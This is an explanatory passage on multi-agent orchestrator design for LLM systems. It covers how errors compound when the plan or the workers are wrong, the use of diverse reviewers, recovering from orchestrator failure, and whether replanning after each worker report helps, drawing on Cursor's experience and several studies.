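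A mistake in the plan can affect every worker. Cursor's first browser had a structure that could not grow into a full browser. Lin attributes this to poor initial instructions, which the workers had followed faithfully.

Checking the workers is not enough, because the plan they follow can also be wrong. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives the chance that at least one error survives as 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n, where n workers each make an error with probability p and the orchestrator catches an error with probability d. With four workers and p = 0.1, the chance is 34 per cent if nobody checks. If the orchestrator catches three errors in four, it falls to just under 10 per cent, about the same as for a single unchecked agent. If the plan is also wrong one time in ten and nobody notices, the chance of failure rises to about 19 per cent, and it would still be 10 per cent if the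 workers made no mistakes.

An orchestrator that checks results against its own faulty plan will approve work that repeats the plan's mistakes, so a separate reviewer has to check the results against the original request. Cursor used several reviewers, some running on different models. One might get a worker's full transcript, another only its output and another only the code. No reviewer caught everything, but each missed different things. Lin suspects that this mix of reviewers contributed a great deal to the quality of the later runs but does not report a run without it.

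Finally, the fleet can stop if the orchestrator fails. When Qi and colleagues made each agent miss one step in five at random, the system with a coordinator lost more than half its score. In their own system, adding an agent that always failed did almost no harm, because the others could still use everything in the store. An operator could get part of this protection by saving the plan, assignments and workers' reports outside the orchestrator, so that a replacement could continue from them. The replacement would still have to find out which workers were running before reassigning their tasks, or it would duplicate their work.

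### Dispatching tasks or following the work

Some orchestrators only dispatch tasks and wait for all the results, while others follow the work and change the plan as reports arrive. Anthropic's early lead agent was the first kind, since it could not redirect its subagents while they searched.

Cursor's experience favours adjusting the plan as work proceeds. The planner that fixed everything in advance could not respond to problems its workers discovered, and one slow worker delayed the next cycle. In the final design, a planner receives each report as it comes in, looks at the latest code and can create new tasks at once. Even a planner that has stopped because its part seemed finished still receives reports and can start again.

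An orchestrator can follow the work without watching each worker. Cursor's final planners have no information about whether a worker has picked up a task, or which worker has it. They make changes between tasks and do not interrupt running workers. The executor that failed had been much more closely involved, since it had to check on workers, review code and make edits itself. Cursor's experience therefore supports replanning after each report, but offers no evidence that interrupting workers helps.

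Agents can sometimes adjust during a task without an orchestrator stepping in, as they did when they received notices in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. The agent that knows most about the task then makes the judgment.

An orchestrator also has to use its power to intervene. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that larger teams did not do better partly because feedback loops are useless if the agents responsible for starting them choose not to. An operator can make replanning automatic by sending every report to the planner as a new message, as Cursor does.

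The controlled studies do not show how much it helps for an orchestrator to keep directing workers after it first assigns tasks. Kim and colleagues let their orchestrator work in rounds but did not test one that assigned tasks only once. ParallACT's problems have only two tasks each, which leaves almost nothing to reassign. A direct test would give the same orchestrator and workers a long project. The orchestrator would revise its plan after each report in half the runs and keep its first plan in the rest.
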